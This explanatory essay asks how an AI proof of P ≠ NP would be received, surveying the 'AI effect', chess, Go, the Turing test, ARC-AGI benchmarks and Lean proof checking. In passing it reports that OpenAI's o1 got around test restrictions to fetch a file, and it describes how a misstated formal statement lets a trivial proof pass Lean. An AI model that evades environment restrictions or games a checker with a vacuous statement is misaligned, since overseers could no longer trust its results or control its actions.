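# How an AI proof of P ≠ NP would be received, and why AI achievements are discounted

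## What discounting an AI achievement means, and what P versus NP asks

P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no method can quickly solve some of these problems. The question was still open as of early December 2026. But AI systems have begun to settle famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so it is worth asking in advance what people would say if one proved P ≠ NP.

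Many people would be delighted by an AI proof of P ≠ NP. If earlier machine achievements are any guide, many others would say that they had expected it, that the machine had only computed, or that this was never the real test of intelligence. Some of these objections would be good, but people would raise others only because a machine had found the proof first. It is easier to decide what counts as a good objection now, while the problem is open, than after a proof, when everyone has a stake in the answer.

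### The AI effect

Researchers in artificial intelligence have complained for more than fifty years about the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of the field, said in 1979 that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". In *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, Garson O'Toole (2024) dated fifteen sayings of this kind, the earliest from 1971.

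The most quoted of them belongs to Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on user interfaces at Xerox's PARC laboratory. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected the wording in his online résumé, *CV*, where he says that his statement, made around 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

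These are different complaints. Hofstadter's wording is about the name of a research field, and a field may reasonably drop a problem once somebody has solved it. O'Toole's example is symbolic mathematics. Programs that factor polynomials and work out integrals began as AI, succeeded, and moved to the study of algorithms, and nobody seems to have lost by the move. Tesler's own wording is about intelligence itself. He suggested that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Experiments are needed to test whether people really reason like that, because the sayings are anecdotes, mostly from AI researchers, who had something to gain from them.

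Rodney Brooks, an AI researcher at MIT, suggested a simpler mechanism: "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." *There's more to AI than meets the eye*, a 2002 column in Prospect, quotes him and already uses the name "AI effect". Its example is handwriting recognition, which people stopped regarding as AI around the time it became a product they could buy.

That same column, however, contains a decent defence of the critics. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a leader of the field, had predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and he expected the result to be something like HAL, the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Anyone who said in 2002 that a handwriting reader fell short of HAL was right, and was judging it by a goal already on record rather than a new one.

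Whether we call a machine "intelligent" shouldn't decide how much its work is worth, but in practice it often does. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, begins with a dinner guest who was impressed by the new language models and then declared them clearly not intelligent. The blogger replies that this is semantics and that ordinary usage settles what words mean, which is fair.

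In a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gave the name "Justaism" to the way people discount language models. Its believers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor (a program that guesses the next fragment of text), function approximator or gigantic autocomplete, and conclude that the larger hopes and fears about AI are fantasy. That doesn't follow, because a mathematician's brain is also "justa" something at some level of description. Aaronson argues that people confuse an empirical question, whether machines will match human performance at every task, with a philosophical one, whether machines truly think. The answer to either could be yes while the answer to the other is no. An AI proof of P ≠ NP would be strong evidence on the empirical question but might have no bearing on the philosophical one.

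### Six responses and three questions

Six responses come up again and again when a machine does something that people had thought hard.

1. It was expected: anyone could see the result coming, so it tells us nothing new about machines.
2. It is only computation: the system searched, or predicted text, and did no thinking.
3. It is not new: the result, or the idea behind it, was already in the literature.
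4. The credit belongs to humans: people built the system, picked the problem and wrote the mathematics that it drew on.
5. Nobody understands it: a proof that no person can follow gives no insight.
6. The next test is the real one: this task turned out not to need intelligence, and some harder task will.

Aaronson's talk gives examples of several of these responses. He imagines an AI that writes thousands of new songs as good as the Beatles' own, and predicts that most people would call this mere technical execution, "which was never the core of their genius anyway". He also imagines a person choosing one work out of an AI's ten thousand, and wonders whether we would say that the human made the real decision and the machine gave technical assistance. The last response on the list often amounts to moving the goalposts, which means replacing a stated test of machine ability with a harder one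 after a machine has passed the first.

One of the sayings on O'Toole's list, from 1982, is "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI". So a machine can lose credit because people understand its program, and also because of the complaint about its proof that "nobody understands it". The two complaints are consistent, but together they make it very hard for a machine to impress anyone.

Any of the six objections can be a good point. Discounting means giving an achievement less credit for a reason that nobody raised beforehand, or that nobody would raise against a human who had done the same thing. An objection is a fair correction if it is true and changes what the achievement shows, whoever or whatever produced it.

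Take an invented case. A conjecture about knots has stood open since 1980, and one morning an AI system proves it.

A topologist says that the decisive lemma is in a 1994 paper, which the announcement does not cite. She could not have objected to this particular fault in advance, so only the standard she applies needs to be older than the result. It is much older, since it is the rule that authors must credit earlier work, and journals hold people to it too. If she is right about the lemma, the system still proved the conjecture but did not find the main idea, so her correction is fair and reduces the system's credit by a definite amount.

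It is discounting to think less of the theorem because, as a columnist writes, the program merely tried combinations until one worked. The description may be accurate, but the conjecture is proved just as well as if a person had filled forty notebooks with failed attempts before finding the proof, and that person would be praised for stamina. The strength of an objection depends on the claim it is aimed at, and this one would be stronger against a press release that said the system reasons like a topologist.

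A colleague may then say that he expected the proof, which can be checked against what he said or did beforehand. He is discounting it if he told a lecture hall the year before that the conjecture would stay open for decades. If he bet money that it would be settled, he is right, though an expected result can still be impressive. Aaronson made a similar bet of $100 against Ernie Davis that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. Two systems reached gold in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42 each, according to Naskrecki's 2026 university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Aaronson can reasonably say that he expected this, while people who put nothing in writing have less evidence that they did.

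Finally, an editor says that proving conjectures was never the point and that the system should try inventing a new branch of topology. Whether the editor has moved the goalposts depends on what the standard was before. The editor has moved them if the magazine had once described proving the knot conjecture as the thing no machine would do.

### Finding a group of friends

P ≠ NP is a statement about problems with yes-or-no answers. One such problem is to decide whether a network of people, some pairs of whom are friends, contains *k* people who are all friends with one another. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. In his example, your boss at Meta wants you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other.

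If somebody hands you 300 names, checking them is dull but easy, because you only have to look up each of the 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs. Fortnow writes that nobody knows an algorithm for finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. In a network of a billion people, the number of groups of 300 has 2,086 digits.

The gap already appears in much smaller networks. In this table, the group is always a quarter of the network, and the computer checks a billion groups a second.

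| People in the network | Friends wanted | Pairs to check in one group | Groups to search | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 15,504 | 16 millionths of a second |
| 40 | 10 | 45 | 848 million | under a second |
| 80 | 20 | 190 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 112 years |
| 160 | 40 | 780 | 8.6 × 10³⁷ | 2.7 × 10²¹ years |
| 400 | 100 | 4,950 | 2.2 × 10⁹⁶ | 7 × 10⁷⁹ years |

Doubling the network multiplies the work of checking by a little over four, but it more than squares the work of searching. By Scientific American's rule of thumb for problems of this type, an exhaustive search with *n* items involves about 2ⁿ cases, which at *n* = 300 already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

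The bottom row of the table is the same problem as the example in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP*. A college must pick 100 students out of 400 for a dormitory, and the dean has a list of pairs who cannot both have places. To match the table, any two students not paired on the list count as friends. No future civilisation could check all the choices one by one, but *P vs NP* concedes that this may only reflect a lack of ingenuity in the programmer. The hard part is determining whether every other method is hopeless too.

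An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some polynomial in the length *n* of the input, such as *n*² or 5*n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time when given a suitable certificate, such as the list of names in the friends problem.

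Google DeepMind's *Conjectures in Complexity Theory*, a set of definitions for computer-checked mathematics, gives the formal definition of NP. A problem is in NP if there is a polynomial *p* and a polynomial-time checking machine such that, for every input *x*, the right answer is "yes" exactly when some certificate *w*, no longer than *p*(|*x*|), makes the machine accept the pair (*x*, *w*). Here |*x*| is the length of *x*. The limit on length keeps the certificate short enough to read in a reasonable time. "Exactly" means that when no group of friends exists, the machine must reject every list of names. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the machine can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Nobody knows whether NP contains any other problems.

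The number *k* has to be part of the input. If it is fixed at 300, trying every group takes on the order of *n*³⁰⁰ steps, which is a polynomial, so the problem is in P even though nobody could run the algorithm. "Polynomial" is an imperfect stand-in for "quick". Fortnow makes the related point that P = NP could turn out true with an algorithm too slow ever to use, while P ≠ NP could coexist with software that does fine on the cases people care about. Someone who responded to a proof of P ≠ NP by saying that it changed little in practice might well be right, whether the proof came from an AI or a human.

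The friends problem belongs to a group of tens of thousands of problems, including colouring maps and planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. So to prove P ≠ NP, it is enough to show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the friends problem, including algorithms nobody has thought of. There are infinitely many, so a computer cannot test them one at a time. However an AI found a proof, the proof would need an argument that covers all of them at once.

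### What Lean certifies

Such a proof would very likely come with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A proof in Lean is formal, meaning that it is written out so completely that a program can check it without understanding it. That program, called the kernel, is small and accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. It doesn't matter how the proof was found. As Naskrecki describes it, a language model can therefore guess wildly at proofs, because the kernel rejects every failed guess with little computation. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, which is the asymmetry behind NP again, with the proof as the certificate.

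The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists ways to check a proof in order of strictness. In everyday use, blue double check marks appear beside a theorem once Lean has accepted it. They appear even when the theorem relies on an earlier result with a hole in its proof (Lean users mark such holes with the word "sorry"), so the next step is to print the list of axioms on which the theorem depends. Three standard axioms are harmless, but any others need explaining. The strictest check uses a tool called comparator, which compares the theorem with a statement that a trusted person has prepared and can run the proof through several independently written kernels. After that, the remaining assumptions are mainly that the logic is sound, the tool is secure, and no bug affects every kernel at once.

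The manual recommends comparator wherever a proof might be malicious, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The rule isn't aimed only at machines, since the manual also recommends comparator for competitions with large rewards, where the cheats might be human. This suspicion ends when the proof passes, while discounting usually continues.

A Lean release can also fail simply because the proof is missing. In September 2026, a company called AIX Global Innovations claimed to have solved all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, including P ≠ NP, on rented quantum hardware for $59,904. It released a Lean package that was supposed to let anyone verify the results. A commentator at PostQuantum examined the package and reported that it did not contain the six finished proofs, which the company's own audit tool confirmed. This objection easily passes all three questions.

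Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis when it is nothing of the kind. Naskrecki gives a small example in which the intended theorem is that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but the formal statement is "if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd." Lean correctly accepts a proof of this statement, because no prime equals 4 and the statement is therefore true without establishing anything about any prime.

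This has happened with P versus NP. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of the seven problems, without solutions. In September 2026 a review found that its P versus NP file encoded certificates incorrectly, which put every yes-or-no problem in NP. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some yes-or-no problems have no algorithm, so those problems are not in P. P ≠ NP was therefore easy to prove under the faulty definition. An AI could have produced a flawless Lean proof of it that had no bearing on groups of friends or anything else of interest. The same review found that the collection's version of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven, was true for an empty reason, much like the prime that equals 4.

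A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For P ≠ NP this is manageable, because the definitions of a machine, polynomial time and a certificate would fit on a few pages however long the proof was. The Lean community's checklist calls for an expert to do this reading unless the theorem is already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Mathlib's maintainers have checked their versions of several famous conjectures.

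Reading the proof may be harder. A September post on Computational Complexity (2026) described the "de Bruijn factor", the ratio of the length of a formal proof to the length of the human one, with the guess that it is very large in complexity theory. That would explain why so few of the field's theorems exist in Lean. If the guess is right, a Lean proof of P ≠ NP could be correct and prove exactly the right statement, but be far too long for anyone to follow. In that case, nobody would understand the proof on the day it came out, but that would be no reason to doubt the theorem.

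## Chess, Go and the Turing test

For decades before a machine won at chess, people argued about what such a win would mean. Some of them published their opinions early and were still giving interviews when it happened, so we can compare what they said before and after.

### Chess

Douglas Hofstadter, who printed the best-known version of Tesler's saying in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), guessed in the same book that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program might do so one day, but he expected it to be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

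IBM's chess machine Deep Blue made the passage topical again. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A columnist in Time called this "species-defining" and noted that The New York Times had put it on page A32. Kasparov recovered to win the match 4–2. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprint of a New York Times report from that month, quotes Hofstadter's revised view: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said you can bypass deep thinking in chess the way you can fly without flapping your wings. In 1979 he had grouped chess with music and literature, but he now ranked them above it because he thought they require a soul.

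It's hard to fault Hofstadter for changing the test. His 1979 guess implied that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. By 1996 a program that could not discuss anything had come close, so the claim was probably false, and he said so in a newspaper. He also named his next test in advance, saying he would feel it was a terrible thing if a computer ever produced music or literature at an artistic level.

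In the rematch of May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black has two replies, which leave White with a score of +3 or −1. After B, the replies leave White with +1 or 0. Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. White should play B, even though A could lead to +3. Deep Blue searched many moves ahead this way and used a formula to score the position at the end of each line. The formula covered about 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure, and IBM's team tuned it with help from grandmasters.

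A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking twelve moves ahead, six for each side, leads to 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, final positions. Examining them all at 200 million a second would take 535 years, but Deep Blue could safely skip most of them. In the example, once the program has found that B is worth 0 and that one reply makes A worth −1, it can ignore Black's other replies to A, because A is already worse than B. If the program examines the best moves first, this method, called alpha-beta pruning, cuts the number of final positions to about 3.7 billion, which would take 18 seconds. Deep Blue also looked further along forcing lines, such as a series of captures.

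Most of the public discussion was about Deep Blue's speed. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives the rates as 200 million positions a second for Deep Blue and two for Kasparov. After the rematch, Johnson wrote in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer* that if speed explained the result, it was no more surprising than if Kasparov had tried to outrun a train. Johnson thought this was too easy an explanation, since one kind of computer, made of neurons, had just lost to another kind, made of microchips.

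The two sides had already argued about this in 1996. Herbert Simon, who had spent his career studying human problem solving, told the Times that Deep Blue was thinking, because it knew where to look and threw out useless possibilities. The philosopher John Searle replied that the machine was "a hunk of junk" and that beating us at chess mattered no more than a pocket calculator beating us at addition. He said that human intelligence needs consciousness and that Deep Blue did not worry about its next move. Searle's objection was not new, since he had been saying for years that running a program is not enough for a mind, but no chess result could have changed his answer. The same is true of the logician Selmer Bringsjord. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he argued after the rematch that computers might regularly checkmate grandmasters and still never be our intellectual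 equals.

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott gave the best answer to the objection that Deep Blue only used brute force. He asked people who insisted that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second how they knew. Usually they knew only that grandmasters are not aware of doing it. He then supposed that a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. When the right one "just occurs" to the player, we call it insight, but if a computer did the same thing, we would see it check all 10,000 and call the process blind. Any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not intelligent, so seeing such steps in a machine is not evidence that it lacks intelligence.

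McDermott nevertheless agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, or was only "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he drew the opposite lesson from the image Hofstadter used, arguing that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. The two men agreed on what the machine did but disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to one way of getting it.

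The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who later took the other side of Aaronson's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, raised the objection from narrowness before the machine won. Writing about Hofstadter's prediction after the 1996 match, he pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. He thought Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding where the machine was weak. Even if a later program overcame that weakness, he wrote, a reasoner who can abstract would still have abilities "immeasurably beyond" one who can't. Fifteen months later a program did overcome it. Because Davis had already made his objection, it was not an excuse for the defeat. But it would have held whoever won, so the 1996 match was never much evidence for it.

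The reply "It was only brute force" was therefore a fair correction to some claims about the win, but it was discounting when people used it against others. Simon, who had once helped design a program that tried to reproduce a grandmaster's thinking, admitted that he had not foreseen a win by brute force. People who had hoped the win would show how humans play chess learned little from it, and could fairly say so. But Kasparov had still lost, and the reply did not show that chess had been easy all along. It also left out the pruning and the 8,000 features, without which the speed would have been useless.

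*Why the Deep Blues?*, an essay on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's website, makes a careful version of the "it was expected" argument, saying that the year was hard to predict but the eventual result was not. Some people had expected it. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. Hofstadter had guessed the opposite, and McDermott had told his students in 1996 that it would take many more years. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called a pawn sacrifice in the first game "a wonderful and extremely human move". A commentator in the Washington Examiner was just as startled, writing, "Machines are not supposed to play this way." Years later, in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov called the machines' superiority "just a matter of time". He may well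 have been right, but he had sounded surprised in February 1996.

### Go

The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked in the 1996 report what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go.

Go was harder for computers than chess partly because it has more moves to search. Players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, and a typical position allows about 250 moves. At Deep Blue's speed and with perfect pruning, a twelve-move search would take 18 seconds in chess and 28 days in Go. It was also harder to judge who was ahead. Counting pieces gives a rough idea in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on the pattern around them, which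 nobody knew how to express as a formula.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to play Go using two neural networks. The first, the policy network, trained on about 30 million positions from human games to predict a strong player's next move. DeepMind then had versions of the program play each other, and used those games to train the second, the value network, to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

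To choose a move, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search. At each step, the search followed the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average result of the lines already tried through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore tries natural-looking moves early, but their bonus shrinks with each try, so it keeps returning to them only if the results are good. After searching many thousands of lines, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

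In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Lee had predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

The objection that the machine won by brute force was much weaker for AlphaGo than for Deep Blue. AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, as human Go players do. But in an earlier match it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, and no person had written its criteria for a good position.

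Move 37 of the second game was stronger evidence against the idea that machines only calculate or copy. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. The policy network gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play it. With *P* that small, the bonus *U* was tiny, so AlphaGo must have chosen the move because the lines that followed it kept turning out well, not because it resembled human play. Lee said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative. The AI effect predicts the opposite change of mind. People still use the move as shorthand for machine originality, and in November 2026 they compared the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with it.

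The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts" had allowed claims of superhuman AI performance at tasks like Go. AlphaGo therefore lost credit for recognising patterns, the human skill that Deep Blue had been faulted for lacking. McDermott's imaginary grandmaster, with his 10,000 remembered positions, would lose credit for the same reason as AlphaGo.

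Literal memorization can't be the explanation, because most Go games soon reach a position that nobody has played before. In 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the program that had beaten Lee. A better version of the complaint is that AlphaGo Zero needed millions of practice games. This objection applies the same standard to everyone, because we would also call a person who needed that many a slow learner.

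The fairest correction came in 2023, when Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength. He used a trick that another program had discovered, slowly encircling a group of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. Few human players of any standard would have missed it. Despite its strength, KataGo had a gap in its understanding of what it means to surround stones, which is central to Go.

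### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 because he thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and must decide which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also predicted that educated people would by then speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

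Some objections to the Turing test are older than the test, and others followed soon after. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that to equal a brain, a machine would have to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols. Turing replied that by this standard you could be sure that another person thinks only by being that person. The philosopher Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that human judges are too easy to fool. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. He argued that it would pass the test without being intelligent. Others thought the test too hard, because the machine has to pretend to be a person while its human competitor can simply answer honestly.

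Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes and then picked the human. The researchers analysed 1,023 of these games. They told some language models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told others also to play a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, writes very short messages and never ends a sentence with a full stop. They also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

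| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with character | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, without | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 in character scored well above that in both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people it was compared with. Turing's forecast set a lower threshold of 30%, which both newer models passed even without the character. ELIZA came close to 30%, and some interrogators judged it to be the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude, which suggests that Gunderson had a point about the judges.

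One could object that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the character. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", since developers could train a model to behave that way by default. They are right that this is possible, but they chose the character after trying five prompts on seven models, and without it GPT-4.5 fooled only 28% of the undergraduates. It is therefore fair to correct the claim by saying that GPT-4.5 passed with coaching.

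They also argue that superficial tricks cannot explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person each time. This seems too strong, because the interrogators mostly made small talk and the reason they gave most often concerned the style of the writing. A machine could win on style alone if its typing seemed more casual than the real person's. Turing had expected the questions to include chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and by 2025 not knowing something had become one of the better signs of being human. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a machine can pass as a person, but weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

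The result made the news but had little visible effect on the argument about whether machines think. Scott Alexander had predicted this in September 2024 in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that language models either had passed the Turing test "without fanfare" or soon would, and that people would decide the test had been wrong.

Alexander argues that milestones stop seeming important once a machine reaches them. His examples are chess, art, protein folding and the Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader needs common sense to know what "it" is. In each case, people had said that success would show real intelligence, and then a machine succeeded in a way that looked like a trick. Alexander offers three explanations: intelligence may be easier to imitate than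 we thought, our egos may be too fragile to credit machines with it, or it may always consist of parts that look unintelligent up close. He endorses all three but leans towards the last, which was McDermott's view in 1997.

He then makes the same argument about danger. In a 2024 test, the testers had set up the environment badly, so OpenAI's model o1 could not reach a file it was supposed to retrieve. It got around the restrictions and fetched the file another way. Years earlier, this would have sounded like a sign of coming catastrophe, but the explanation was dull and few people minded. Alexander expects this to keep happening, so that nothing will seem frightening once a real AI has done it. He admits that he can't quite say that the people who shrug it off are wrong.

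His evidence has a weakness, because it says that "people" set the milestones and "people" dismissed them without showing that they were the same people. If one group said that chess needed intelligence and another group said in 1997 that it didn't, nobody moved the goalposts. Hofstadter is a useful example because he did both. Ernest Davis is another. He helped develop the Winograd schemas as a test, and in 2022 he and his colleagues published a history of it called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Some of the dismissals are also out of date. In 2024 Alexander could fairly say that AI proved new theorems only in one narrow field, and not ones that anybody cared about, but that is no longer true.

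### Tests that fill up

Alexander thought people hardly dared to propose milestones any more, but François Chollet, an AI researcher, has proposed three. In his first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill rather than how much skill it already has.

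The test lasted five years. In December 2024 its organisers wrote in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that its survival through a contest with a $600,000 grand prize was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Later that month OpenAI announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computing power. In March 2025 Chollet and colleagues replaced the test with the harder puzzles described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In March 2026 the foundation added ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions.

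| Test | Launched | Early score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

At the end of 2025, the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, and the best commercial system scored 54% at $30 a puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A year later, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 87% with an openly available model on four modest graphics cards and no internet connection. The contest's winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

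The early AI models were bad at the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the reported figures make the gap between them and humans look bigger than it was. The foundation announced that humans could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, while the AI figure measures efficiency. If a good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. A machine that finished every level in twice as many actions as the human would therefore score 25%, and one that took ten times as many would score 1%.

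The later scores caused a dispute. The foundation had ruled at the launch that official scores would not use a harness (special software around the model), because one harness had raised a model from 0% to 97% on one game and left it at 0% on another. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official setup threw away the model's reasoning after each move. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%, again with the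 adapter.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) correctly criticized news reports for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that an older OpenAI model scored without it. Its headline claim, that the score did not belong to the model, is less convincing. The adapter contains no hints about the games and lets the system remember its recent thinking, as every human player could. Nobody would treat a person's score without that memory as their true ability.

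In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) called the result "great and impressive" but not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was replying to a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the model was AGI. Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models, but the test's designers agreed with him that the result did not prove AGI.

Replacing a test is often just good measurement, because once every good model scores 95%, the test can't rank them. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that lasted less time than most forecasts predicted, had this problem. A new test can also repair a fault in the old one. The foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the ARC puzzles' own code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. The model had evidently seen many ARC puzzles in training, which is a reason to set a new test, just as it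 would be if a student had practised on near-copies of an exam.

Whether a new test moves the goalposts also depends on when people announce it and what they then say about the old result. The foundation described its plans for ARC-AGI-3 in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) in January 2026, when the best systems still failed nearly half of ARC-AGI-2. It still credits the early reasoning models with a real advance. Moving the goalposts would have meant waiting until a system passed and then declaring that the old test had never measured anything. That is easier to do with a test than with a theorem, because a puzzle score matters only as evidence about the solver. A proof of P ≠ NP would settle the question even if everyone then agreed that some other problem was the real test.

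The foundation describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target", but Chollet has set an end point. He says AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, will require genuinely new ideas. Chollet will have kept to his rule if ordinary people find its tasks easy, but he will have moved the goalposts if most people can't do them either.

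## Computer proofs from the four colour theorem to the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians began arguing about machine proofs in 1976. They made three complaints that people still make and often confuse: the proof may be wrong, nobody can survey it (read it from start to finish and follow every step), and it doesn't explain why the theorem is true. These faults can occur separately. For example, a page of algebra can be correct and easy to follow without showing why the answer came out as it did.

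### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England when he noticed that four colours were enough to make every county differ from its neighbours. He asked whether this was true of every map. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later.

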